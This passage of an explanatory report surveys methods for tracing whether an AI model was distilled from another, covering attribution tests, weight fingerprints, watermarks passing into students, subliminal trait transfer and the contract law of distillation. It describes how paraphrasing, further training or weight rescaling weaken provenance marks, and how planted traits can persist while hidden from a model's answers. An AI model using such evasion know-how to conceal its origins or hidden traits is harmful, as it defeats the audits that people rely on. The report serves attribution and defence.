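In those trials the tester always had to name a teacher. To see how often the test names the wrong one, the team trained two groups of 19 small students, one on mathematics and one on conversation, and ran the test with and without the true teacher in the pool. SCOUT identified the true teacher for 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students when it was in the pool, and named no teacher for any student when it wasn't. That is a good result, but 38 trials are few, and a test with a true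 false-alarm rate of 7.5% would still produce no false alarms in 38 trials about 5% of the time.

The result can also depend on the settings. On one set of conversational prompts, discarding 25% of the patterns instead of 15% cut the correct matches from twelve to one.

### Using an earlier version of the student

A tester who has an earlier version of the student can measure what changed. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, give each candidate teacher the score

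$$f = \ell_R-\ell_S$$

where $\ell_S$ is the average of $-\log q$ per token when the student $S$ reads the candidate's answer, and $\ell_R$ is the same average for the earlier version $R$. The score is high if later training made that candidate's way of answering more probable. This method, DistillDetect, requires token probabilities from both versions of the student, but only text from the candidates.

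The test depends on the comparison with the earlier version. Using the student's probabilities alone, the team never identified two of its three teachers. With the comparison, it identified the right teacher for all 19 students it had trained. As few as 32 training examples could produce a match, so a match doesn't show how much a student learned.

The test's accuracy depends on which earlier version of the model the tester has. Jang and colleagues used DistillDetect with mathematics prompts to test their twelve R1 descendants. They got all twelve right when they compared them with the Qwen models from before the distillation, but only three when they used the already distilled versions, because R1 had then influenced both models in each comparison.

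A more serious problem for second-hand distillation is that the method relies on reasoning traces, which owners of closed models usually hide. When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's traces and kept only its final answers, accuracy on real distilled models fell from 100% to zero.

### Tracing a student's reasoning sentence by sentence

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, wanted to know whether a distilled model still reasons like its teacher on new problems. They had the distilled model solve a problem, split its working into sentences, and fed the text back through three models: the teacher, the student as it was before distillation, and the distilled student. Each model's probability for a sentence is the geometric mean of its probabilities for the tokens:

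$$p=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\Big)$$

The team then sorted the sentences into types using two thresholds, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They set $\alpha$ to 0.1 after asking ten people which differences looked negligible on a chart, and chose a $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.2 for each model and test so that the types separated cleanly. The probabilities below are invented.

| Type | Rule, applied in this order | Teacher | Original student | Distilled student |
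|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | All three within $\alpha$ | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Teacher | Teacher above original student by more than $\beta$ | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Student | Original student above teacher by more than $\beta$ | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Boosted | Everything else | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

In three distilled models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the reasoning on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start.

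The method wasn't designed to identify an unknown teacher, and there is little evidence that it can. Liu and colleagues analyzed a student of R1 twice, once with R1 as the supposed teacher and once with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The analysis found fewer teacher sentences with gpt-oss-120b, the wrong teacher. The test covered only one student and two candidate teachers, and the team gives no error rate.

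The method can also go wrong on long texts. One student came from a Qwen model that could handle only about 4,000 tokens. Beyond that length, the original model gave low probabilities to everything, so the method attributed nearly every sentence to the teacher. Any other teacher that can handle long texts might have looked like the source too.

### Comparing weights

A fine-tuned copy is much easier to identify than a model trained on outputs. Training from scratch starts with billions of random weights, and two separate runs practically never end with the same ones. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only a little, so the copy's weights stay too close to the original's for chance to explain. Similar writing is weaker evidence, because two models can write alike for many innocent reasons, such as having learned from the same web pages.

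Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, reduce each weight matrix $W$ to a single number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

$$t(W)=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

They calculate this for one type of matrix in every layer, which gives a sequence of numbers for each model. To compare models with different numbers of layers, they stretch the shorter sequence to the length of the longer one. The similarity is the correlation between the two sequences, averaged over seven types of matrix. For example, if a four-layer model has the values 10, 12, 15 and 14, a fine-tuned copy might have 10.1, 12.0, 15.1 and 14.1, a correlation above 0.999. An unrelated model with 14, 11, 12 and 15 would have a correlation of about −0.08 with the original.

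In a test on more than 110 pairs of open-weight models, pairs that shared a base scored high, and their scores never overlapped with those of pairs that were only from the same series, such as two sizes of Qwen. Three older methods also gave high scores to pairs with a shared base, but they had trouble telling models of the same series from unrelated ones. That weakness matters less to someone looking for a fine-tuned copy.

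The link between a model's weights and those of its ancestor survives a lot of further training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) tested a weight fingerprint on descendants of Llama 2 7B trained on 5 million to 500 billion more tokens. For the descendant with the least further training, the p-value was about $10^{-41}$. The fingerprint also distinguished a model's descendants from those of a second model trained on the same data but with different random starting weights.

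Weight comparison can also fail. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) reports that its version works less well on smaller models. According to *FNF* (2026), someone can reorder and rescale a model's weights without changing its outputs, which defeats simple comparisons. Reordering doesn't affect Chen and colleagues' number, because a sum of squares is the same in any order, but rescaling some layers more than others would change it. Many methods also can't compare models of different shapes. *FNF* cites Solar 10.7B, which its developers made by expanding Mistral 7B from 32 layers to 48.

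### Running the tests on a chain

| Test | Needed from C | Needed from the candidate teacher | Usable when A is closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | Text | Text | Yes |
| DistillDetect | Token probabilities, plus an earlier version of C | Text, preferably with reasoning traces | Poorly, if A hides its traces |
| Provenance tracing | Token probabilities, plus C's starting model | Token probabilities | No |
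| Weight comparison | Weights | Weights | No |

Weight comparison can therefore link C to B but never to A. It would also fail to detect Inkling's link to Kimi K2.5, which is only through outputs.

SCOUT has identified A from C in one kind of chain. In Jang and colleagues' twelve models, A is R1, B is one of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, and C is another group's further-trained version of B. The alleged chain from Claude through K2.5 to Composer 2 has the same structure, with outputs passed on at the first step and weights at the second. But the candidate pool didn't include B, so the trial doesn't show whether SCOUT would have identified B instead of A.

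None of these studies tested a two-step chain in which each model trains on the previous model's outputs, like the one from Claude through K2.5 to Inkling. Rawat and colleagues leave such chains to future work, and also leave open what happens if B rewrites A's data before the student sees it. Researchers could test a chain fairly cheaply by training B on A's answers, then training one copy of a small model on A's answers and another on B's, and counting how often the test confuses the two copies' teachers.

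The nearest evidence is discouraging. Jang and colleagues tested seven models that had learned from R1. SCOUT picked R1 as the teacher of all seven, but when each model's pool of candidates also included the other six, it picked R1 for only one. None of the seven had taught another, so a tester who took the results at face value could infer a second-hand chain that never existed. DistillDetect, which had the models' pre-distillation versions, still got six of the seven right.

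There is a mathematical reason why more careful reading of the text may not help. Take two possible histories: C learned from A, or C learned from B after B had learned from A. Let $TV$ be the total variation distance between the answers C would give under each history. It is 0 if the answers would be distributed identically and 1 if they could never coincide. If the two histories are equally likely beforehand, no test based on the answers alone can be right more often than

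$$\frac{1+TV}{2}$$

If $TV$ is 0.2, the limit is 60%. Collecting more answers can raise $TV$, but only if the two histories produce some difference, and that difference shrinks as B imitates A more faithfully.

Hidden reasoning also biases the test towards B. Someone testing Inkling with DistillDetect could use K2.5's full traces but only Claude's answers or summaries, so Claude would probably score low even if Thinking Machines had used it. Rawat and colleagues make the same point about OpenAI's o1.

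Their exploratory results on well-known models are hard to interpret. R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and when they tested R1 itself, o1 and an earlier preview of QwQ came out near the top. Together, these results would make QwQ-32B a second-hand student of o1. But the best matches for OpenAI's own GPT-OSS were R1 and the QwQ preview. If all these models had learned from o1 in some way, that would explain the result even if OpenAI had trained on neither R1 nor the preview. The team had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS and calls all these findings preliminary. One of its members works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

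**If the true teacher isn't in the pool**, a test that must pick a model from it will pick the wrong one. Allowing the test to pick none helps, but this depends on a threshold that may not suit an unfamiliar teacher. Rawat and colleagues fitted their threshold without any students of the teacher under test, then removed that teacher from the pool. DistillDetect wrongly attributed 5 of 19 students to another model.

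A small pool of candidate teachers can also leave out the right one. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an open language model to predict text from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, then checked which version best predicted other models' text. The method identified the right teacher for six students with known teachers. Claude was the best match for 85% of the texts from each of Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, and GPT was the best match for 91% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

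This gives some support to the claim that the Kimi models learned from Claude, because it doesn't rely on Anthropic's logs or the names the models give themselves. But the candidate teachers included no open-weight models, so GLM's resemblance to Claude could have come through Kimi. Ko and colleagues' test could also reject all three families. For two models with no reported link to any of them, it did so for about 70% of the texts but still assigned the rest to one of the three.

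**If several teachers contributed**, SCOUT still names at most one. Two equally strong teachers would leave little gap between the best match and the runner-up, so SCOUT would probably name neither. The underlying scores can reveal more. Dream-7B learned from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its scores moved towards both and stayed there after further training, though Jang and colleagues knew which two teachers to look for. Liu and colleagues studied LIMO-v2, which learned from R1 and QwQ. From their figures, R1 seems to have helped more with science questions, but if QwQ itself learned from R1, the two contributions are hard to separate.

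If a model learned from one teacher after another, the later teacher can hide the earlier one. Jang and colleagues trained students on one teacher, then on 800 answers from another. After a quarter of the second round, SCOUT identified the second teacher in all 36 cases. In a similar experiment, they removed the second teacher from the pool at the end, and the first ranked highest in only 6 of 18 cases, no better than chance. Reinforcement learning didn't hide the earlier teacher in the models they tracked, so K2.5's signature might have survived the long reinforcement learning that came after Inkling's early fine-tuning. None of these teams tested Inkling.

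### How often a positive result is right

Even an accurate test can mislead if few of the models it screens learned from A. Suppose that 5% of models did, that the test detects 80% of those, and that it gives a false alarm for 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 models:

- 500 learned from A, and the test flags 400 of them.
- 9,500 did not, and the test flags 95 of them.

A positive result is then right in 400 of 495 cases, about 81%. SCOUT's 38 clean trials don't rule out a false-alarm rate of 7.5%, which would produce about 712 false alarms and make a positive result right only 36% of the time.

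Now suppose that another 10% of models learned from B but never directly from A. Because B resembles A, the test also matches some of B's students to A. The remaining 8,500 models still produce 85 false alarms.

| Share of B's students matched to A | True positives | B's students flagged | Other false alarms | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 10 | 85 | 81% |
| 10% | 400 | 100 | 85 | 68% |
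| 50% | 400 | 500 | 85 | 41% |
| 80% | 400 | 800 | 85 | 31% |

Nobody has measured the share in the first column for a real A and B. If it is 50%, most of the models that the test flags as A's students never learned directly from A.

These percentages are for the claim that C learned from A directly. If the claim is only that C descends from A, directly or indirectly, and B did learn from A, then positive results for B's students are also correct. At 50% confusion, a positive result would be right in 900 of 985 cases, or 91%. A positive result can therefore be good evidence that A's capability reached C even when it is poor evidence that C's developer used A.

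The 5% starting probability suits someone screening many models at random. It should be higher for a model that people already suspect. If it is 50%, and the test has 80% detection and 1% false alarms, a positive result is right about 99% of the time. But if people suspect the model because it sounds like Claude, a test of writing style adds little new evidence.

### What a court, a regulator or a buyer would need

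In an American civil case, the claimant usually has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. A figure of 81% would nominally meet that standard, but the other side could challenge every number behind it. Federal judges also consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, and no error rate is known for telling A from B. A claim that C's developer broke A's terms also requires proof that the developer accepted them, and a model's writing style can't prove that. Jang and colleagues warn against treating a positive result as conclusive or a negative one as proof that the developer never used a teacher.

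An attribution test is therefore most useful in court as a reason to demand training records, which can show directly what the developer used. A strong weight match, however, can supply most of the evidence that model C came from model B's weights, provided the expert has ruled out a common ancestor.

A regulator with the power to request documents can do so on weaker evidence than it would need for a fine, because a mistaken request does much less harm than a mistaken fine. If a developer's training summary lists no outside teacher and two different tests point to the same one, the regulator has enough reason to ask for the data records, and it should base any fine on those records.

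A buyer can act without proof. If a similar model is available, a 40% chance that C had an undisclosed teacher may be enough reason to choose the other model, or to ask for a warranty that covers the cost of a dispute. The buyer can also ask for better evidence than an outsider could get, such as a confidential weight comparison or access to a version of C from before post-training. A developer with nothing to hide may still refuse these requests, but it can usually say in writing which models generated its training data.

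## Marks that pass from teacher to student, and how far they travel

Attribution tests rely on a teacher's natural way of writing, which other models may share. The owner of a source model can instead plant a pattern in its outputs that no unrelated model would produce by chance, and a student trained on those outputs may inherit a trace of it. Students can also pick up marks that nobody planted, such as preferences that the training data never mentions or passages that the teacher memorised. Several of these marks are known to pass from A to B, but there is much less evidence on whether they then reach C.

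### How a watermark gets into a student

A model often has several good choices for its next word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but a watermark uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check the text for the resulting pattern.

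The simplest scheme to test for uses a "green list". The key and the last $k$ tokens together select a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as green, with a new selection for each different run of $k$ tokens. The owner then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose green tokens. A tester with the key counts the green tokens, $S$, among $N$ tokens and computes

$$z=\frac{S-\gamma N}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)N}}$$

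which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.25 and a student's text is 26% green. In 10,000 tokens this gives a $z$ of 2.3, which chance alone would produce about once in 100 tries. In 100,000 tokens the same 26% gives 7.3, which chance would produce about once in 7 trillion. So even a very faint trace is detectable if the tester can collect enough text.

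The student can inherit the trace without learning the key. It learns to predict the teacher's tokens, and particular tokens are more likely after certain runs of words. Since the green list after one run is unrelated to the list after another, the trace appears only after runs that occurred in the training text.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a language model's watermark can be detected in a student trained on its text. They had Llama 2 write 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the older Llama 1 on mixtures of these and unmarked text. With access to the student's weights, they detected the watermark when only 5% of the training text carried it. The p-value, the probability of so strong a result if the student had never seen the watermark, was below $10^{-5}$. With access only to the student's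 answers, they needed about 10% of the text to be watermarked. A teacher's owner who had kept the exact answers the student learned from could detect the watermark with as little as 1%, even without the weights.

Longer runs make the watermark much harder to detect in the student. In a separate experiment with fully watermarked training text, the typical p-value was about $10^{-44}$ for $k=1$, $10^{-10}$ for $k=2$ and 0.04 for $k=4$. Longer runs recur less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn what follows them.

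The test can also give a strong false positive. When Sander and colleagues counted phrases that a student might have copied from a watermarked prompt, the test gave a p-value below $10^{-30}$ for a student that had never seen the watermark in training. An expert who presents a tiny p-value should therefore also show the same test's results on models known to be clean.

Green lists slightly change what the teacher writes. Some other watermarks avoid this by changing only the source of the randomness. In one called Gumbel-max, the key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, and the model writes the token with the largest value of

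$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the model's own probability for that token. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and the number 0.3, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and the number 0.8. The values are 0.13 and 0.57, so the model writes "grey". Over many contexts it would still write "overcast" 60% of the time. The tester adds up $-\ln(1-R)$ for the tokens in a text, which averages 1 per token in ordinary writing and more in watermarked writing.

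Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a related method from Google DeepMind. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested three watermarks, Gumbel-max, SynthID and their own, by distilling a 14-billion-parameter model into a 3-billion-parameter one. All three marks passed to the student, but the researchers tested for them under the easiest conditions, with access to the student's weights and its exact training text.

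Claude's watermark almost certainly can't help establish the chain from Claude through Kimi K2.5 to Inkling. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises marks from launch for models released in the EU from 2 August 2026, but K2.5 and Inkling were both already out by then. Anthropic said in mid-August that it was still adding the mark to older models. Even in new models, the mark is sparse in factual text and most code, where few words are interchangeable, so a student trained mainly on code may inherit very little of it.

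### Detecting the mark from a student's answers

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, describe a more sensitive test that needs only the suspect's answers. It works as follows:

1. The teacher's owner generates answers to one kind of prompt under the real key and under 999 decoy keys.
2. A small unmarked model reads each set of answers, and the suspect's answers too. For each set, the tester calculates the gradient, which is the change to the small model's weights that would make that text more probable.
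3. The tester removes the directions that answers from ordinary, unmarked models have in common.
4. The tester ranks all 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients align with the suspect's.

If the suspect has no connection to the real key, that key is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. First place therefore gives a p-value of 0.001.

The team trained 1,200 students from 24 starting models for each number of preceding tokens the watermark depended on. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the older method. The teacher was a Qwen descendant, but with the one-token watermark and a 1% false-alarm rate, the test also detected 84 to 100% of the students built from each Llama model. A watermark can therefore pass to a student with a different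 base model in a single step.

The test is much less reliable when marked examples are mixed with unmarked ones. With three-token runs, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples carried the mark, and it detected more than nine in ten students only when about 75% did. Developers often combine several teachers. Thinking Machines, for example, used a group of open-weight models for Inkling's starter data. The share of examples carrying any one teacher's mark could therefore easily be too small for this test to detect.

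The tester also has to look for the mark in the subject the student was distilled on. Students distilled on mathematics showed the mark clearly on similar mathematics problems but hardly at all on code or chat. A negative result on chat prompts is therefore almost no evidence that the developer didn't copy the teacher's mathematics.

Paraphrasing weakens the trace, and more thorough paraphrasing weakens it more. When Chang and colleagues had another model lightly rewrite the teacher's text before training, the test still detected at least 90% of students at a 5% false-alarm rate. After heavier rewriting, it detected at most 33%. The watermark is in the teacher's choice of words, which paraphrasing changes. For the same reason, the translations of o1's answers that the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers used would probably have lost any watermark in o1's wording.

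Later training can also hide the mark. After further supervised training on unmarked text, the test detected only 1 to 16% of students at a 1% false-alarm rate. A test using the weights and the student's original training text still detected 82 to 100%, although the team notes that this may only show that the student remembered that text. Reinforcement learning barely affected detection, but the runs were small and changed the weights far less than the supervised training did. These runs are weak evidence about a model like Inkling, which had far more reinforcement learning.

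### Marks designed for students to learn

Ordinary watermarks are meant to identify text, and any trace in a student is a side effect. A distillation fingerprint is designed to end up in the student. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a stand-in student to estimate which tokens would teach a real one to favour the green list. If $q_v$ is the stand-in's probability for token $v$ and $G$ is its total probability for green tokens, the method shifts the teacher's preference for $v$ in proportion to

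$$q_v\,(\mathbb{1}[v\text{ is green}]-G)$$

The bracket is positive for green tokens and negative for the rest. Multiplying by $q_v$ concentrates the change on tokens the student is likely to use, so the owner doesn't degrade the teacher's writing by promoting green tokens that hardly fit. On school mathematics problems, this lowered the p-value to 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary green list at the same teacher accuracy. It also worked when the real student had a different architecture from the stand-in. But a p-value of 0.01 is still far too weak for screening thousands of models.

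A mark can even pass through grades. In *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a judge model scores the student's answers, and the student never sees any text the judge wrote. If an answer is good enough, the judge raises or lowers its score by 5% of the scoring range depending on some harmless choice, such as the style of quotation marks or whether a program works top-down or bottom-up. Reinforcement learning then pushes the student towards the preferred choices. When the judge used one such choice at a time, students' agreement with its secret preference rose by 6 to 65 percentage points, while their accuracy barely changed. The team ran a full test in two settings, and the test detected all eight marked students and flagged none of the 40 unmarked models from other families.

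These habits might travel further along a chain than a green list does. If B has learned to write programs bottom-up, the habit is plainly visible in the text C learns from. Nobody seems to have tested this, and C's later training could easily replace the habit.

An inherited mark also makes it harder to tell who copied whom. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that a student can learn to write strongly watermarked text, though fine-tuning on normal text removes this ability. So B's text could appear to come from A, and C could inherit A's mark even if its developer never used A. Chang and colleagues treat a positive result as evidence that the suspect trained on the teacher's own text. In a second-hand chain, it supports only the broader claim that the suspect learned from that text, directly or through other models. The 2023 paper also warns that someone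 could forge a mark to damage another model's reputation.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained only on those numbers sometimes came to name cats as its favourite animal. Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

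In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a trait passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same base model or from ones that behave very similarly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a plausible reason. A trait works like a push in one direction on the numbers inside the network, which slightly changes the sequences the teacher writes. A student with the same internal layout can predict those sequences better by shifting its own numbers in the same direction, so it picks up the trait. Across ten traits, directions taken from Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B helped mostly in predicting text written by the same model, and less reliably in predicting text written by the other.

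Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Most experiments with open models use low-rank training (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The LoRA paper argues that the effect is a by-product of this method, and in its experiments the effect disappears when all the weights can change. The steering-vector paper also finds the effect reliable only with low-rank training, but treats this as part of how the effect works. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal transfer in eight further tasks, all with Qwen2.5-7B and low-rank training. This makes number sequences less likely to be a special case, but doesn't settle the dispute.

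A trait can show up in a different kind of output from the data that carried it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used number sequences to pass a preference for an animal from one vision-language model to another. When the student model then interpreted prompts for an image generator, the generator drew the animal more often. The team could also identify nearly every student's trait from its weights, including traits that never appeared in the pictures. This is a promising way to check an open-weight model for traits that don't show in its answers.

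Newer evidence suggests that the type of data is what limits the transfer of traits between different base models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports that Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary language can carry a trait between different architectures. They suggest that number sequences mostly fail to do so because different models represent numbers differently. Zhong's experiment, in which OLMo picked up Claude's name from everyday answers that never mentioned it, fits this explanation. Real distillation uses ordinary language, so the failures with numbers give little reason to expect that traits won't transfer.

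### Ten generations from one base

Until September 2026, experiments on subliminal learning had covered only one step from teacher to student. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed a preference for owls through ten steps. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 answers that named the owl. This teacher generated 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and a filter kept only those containing nothing but digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the same base model was trained on the remaining sequences and then generated new ones, which were used to train the next copy. The researchers ran three such lineages.

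The researchers measured the preference for owls in two ways. A keyword screen counted how often a model named the owl in 60 answers to questions about choosing an animal. An internal probe measured how far the model's activations had moved from the base model's in the direction of an owl-preferring teacher's. To keep the probe independent, the researchers built each lineage's direction from the teachers of the other two lineages.

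| Model | Answers naming the owl | Probe, as a share of the teacher's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 1 |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% | 0.71 to 0.80 |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% | 0.56 to 0.58 |
| Generation 10, default instructions removed | 0% | 0.26 to 0.29 |

The untreated base never named the owl in 300 answers. Each step after the first passed on about 90% of the behaviour on average. If every step had passed on 55.6%, only about 0.3% would have remained at generation ten. The first step was different, though, because the teacher had learned from text about owls, while every later model learned only from numbers.

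The bottom row matters most for anyone testing a model. When the researchers removed the short default instruction that Qwen normally receives before each conversation, the tenth-generation students never named the owl in 180 answers, yet the probe stayed positive on every prompt. The teachers still named the owl in 75 to 87% of answers under the same conditions, so the questions don't explain why the students failed to name it.

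The researchers then added the internal difference between a tenth-generation student and the base model to an untreated copy of the base model while it was writing. With the default instruction removed, that copy named the owl in 18.9% of answers, although the student itself never had. The same procedure using a control model with no owl-preferring ancestor produced no owls. The students therefore still had something that could produce the preference, even where their answers showed no sign of it.

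The experiment tested only one strong, harmless trait, using low-rank training and the same base model at every step. The researchers chose two of the three starting seeds because those teachers' outputs passed the filter at high rates. Eight teachers all named the owl every time, but the share of their outputs that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a fourth lineage, so few sequences passed that the students hardly learned the trait. The decay rates so far describe these three lineages, not a typical chain. Ten generations are also too few to show whether the preference would eventually disappear or level off.

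### Memorised text as an accidental mark

A student may also inherit particular passages of text. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted OLMo 2 with only the markers that open a user's turn. The model wrote questions and answers, many of them close copies of its post-training data. One was a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with several options changed but the same garbled working, in which $6^4$ had become "64". The two texts scored only 0.70 for similarity of characters but 0.99 for similarity of meaning. Comparing characters alone would have made the amount of memorised data look at least ten times smaller.

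This could help establish the link from A to B. If B repeats an unpublished answer that A gave to a suspected account, including an odd mistake, that is much better evidence than a similar writing style. The test requires access to A's logs, and the tester has to rule out that B learned the answer from a public copy or from a source that A had also memorised.

Barbero and colleagues argue that anyone who distils an open model is partly training on that model's original data. To support this, they trained a new model on text extracted from an open model, and it recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance. They don't measure how many recognisable passages survive in an ordinary student model. A garbled exponent might pass from model A to model C through model B, but only if B happens to write it out while C's developer is collecting data.

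### What might reach C when the bases differ

As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, Claude, Kimi K2.5 and Inkling do not share a base, so a trait carried only by data such as number sequences would probably fail to pass at either step. Traits carried by ordinary language might get through. Transfer is more likely when C's developer fine-tunes B's weights, as Cursor did with K2.5, or when two developers start from the same open base and one trains on the other's outputs.

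A watermark is hard to pass from A to C because B generates all the text C learns from and doesn't have A's key. The mark can reach C only through the slight biases B learned from A. As an invented example, suppose a green-list watermark has $\gamma=0.25$, A's text is 40% green, and each step passes on a tenth of the excess over 25%.

| Text from | Share green | Tokens needed for $z=4$ |
|---|---|---|
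| A | 40% | about 130 |
| B | 26.5% | about 13,000 |
| C | 25.15% | about 1.3 million |

Each step multiplies the text needed by 100. A sample of 1.3 million tokens is still practical, since Chang and colleagues read about a million from each suspect model. But if each step passed on only 3% of the excess, testing C would take about 165 million tokens. A's owner would usually do better to test B, whose weights anyone can download, and then look for documents or other tests that link B to C.

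The missing experiment would use a different base model for each of A, B and C. Researchers would watermark A's answers, train B on them, have B write new answers without the key, and train C on those. They would then test C for A's key against a set of decoys. They would also train two comparison models from the same base as C, one directly on A's answers, to check whether the test distinguishes direct from second-hand training, and one on answers from a version of B that had never seen the watermark, to check for false alarms. Repeating the experiment with a planted preference, passed on through numbers in one run and ordinary language in another, would show whether hidden traits can survive two changes of base model. Small models would be enough for a first answer.

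## Reading the terms and licences along the chain

Even if someone proves that C descends from A, C's developer may owe A's owner nothing. Much depends on what each developer in the chain agreed to, and with whom. The relevant documents are A's terms of service, B's licence and, if C's developer paid another company to run B, that company's terms.

### What the closed model's owner forbids

Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* forbids using Claude's outputs "to train models that are competitive with Anthropic's own". Customers may train sentiment classifiers, summarisers and search tools, but not general-purpose chatbots. The page isn't entirely consistent. It opens with a ban on training any AI model without written permission, and its list of forbidden uses includes "Using Outputs as training targets for models". That would cover a summariser trained on Claude's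 summaries, which the page seems to allow.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for companies and developers, has different wording. A customer may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models. The ban depends on the customer's purpose in using Claude. A company that collected Claude's answers to run a help desk, and decided a year later to train a chatbot on them, could argue that it never accessed Claude for that purpose. Anthropic could point to the help page, but the agreement covers only the contract's own text and the documents it incorporates, and the contract doesn't name the help page as one of them.

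That argument is harder to make under OpenAI's terms because they restrict the outputs themselves. The *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals, forbid them to "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and the *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for businesses adds two exceptions. A customer may train a model that classifies or organises data, provided the customer doesn't distribute it, and may fine-tune OpenAI's models through OpenAI's service.

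Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's business contract defines "compete". A general chatbot clearly competes with Claude and GPT, but whether a small model for reading medical forms does is less clear. The companies' past tolerance of distillation also offers little protection. Under Anthropic's contract, a delay in enforcing a term doesn't waive it, and under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, waiving one breach doesn't excuse a later one.

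The contracts differ more in what a breach could cost. Suppose a customer spends $50,000 on queries in a year and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and limit damages to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, so Anthropic could recover at most $50,000 under the contract, unless a court refused to apply the limit to deliberate fraud. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lets it claim lost profits when a customer breaks the usage restrictions, and removes the overall limit on damages for wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' archive entry *OpenAI Business Terms* dates the current agreement 1 January 2026, so those exceptions need checking against the newer text. Both companies can also ask a court to order the customer to stop, which may be worth more than damages.

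### Why a stranger isn't bound

American courts enforce terms that people accept by clicking or by opening a box. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, from the legal newsletter Legal Layer, cites *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, in which a court upheld a licence restricting the use of data that copyright alone wouldn't have protected. But the court also noted that the licence wouldn't bind someone who found a copy of the product on the street. This limit is called privity, and someone who downloads B's weights is in much the same position as the finder.

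The Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source projects, reached a similar conclusion from the contracts themselves. In a draft review from August 2026, it checked whether the terms of AI tools place restrictions on generated text or code that also bind later recipients. It found none in the public terms for Claude, ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. The Foundation was considering whether its projects could accept AI-written code, not whether laboratories could train on it, but a restriction that doesn't bind the next user of code probably doesn't bind the next user of a dataset either.

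The definitions may even protect some of A's own customers. OpenAI's business agreement defines "Output" as what the service produces from that customer's input, which excludes answers to other users' questions. On a literal reading, an OpenAI customer could therefore train on a stranger's published collection of GPT answers without breaking the ban on using Output. The ban would apply even less clearly to training on B's answers, because they don't come from OpenAI's service. Anthropic's contract leads to a similar result, because a developer doesn't access Claude by running Kimi K2.5. These are readings of the text, and a court might instead consider what the parties meant the ban to achieve.

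### When an outsider can still be liable

A person who never accepted A's terms may still be liable for persuading someone else to break them, which American law calls inducing a breach of contract. In California, for example, the claimant has to show that this person knew about the contract, deliberately acted to bring about a breach, and caused harm.

Suppose a laboratory pays a reseller to collect answers from Claude. The reseller holds the account and breaks Anthropic's terms, but Anthropic could also sue the laboratory for inducing the breach. A different company that downloads the resulting open model a year later did not induce the breach, because the breach had already happened, even if the company knows the model was distilled from Claude. That would change if the company paid the laboratory to collect answers from the newest Claude for the model's next version.

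The rule is stricter for existing customers. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid supporting a third party's attempt to build a competing model, and its consumer terms forbid helping another person do so. A Claude customer who runs queries to help a rival lab build such a model therefore breaks their own contract, even if they never train a model themselves.

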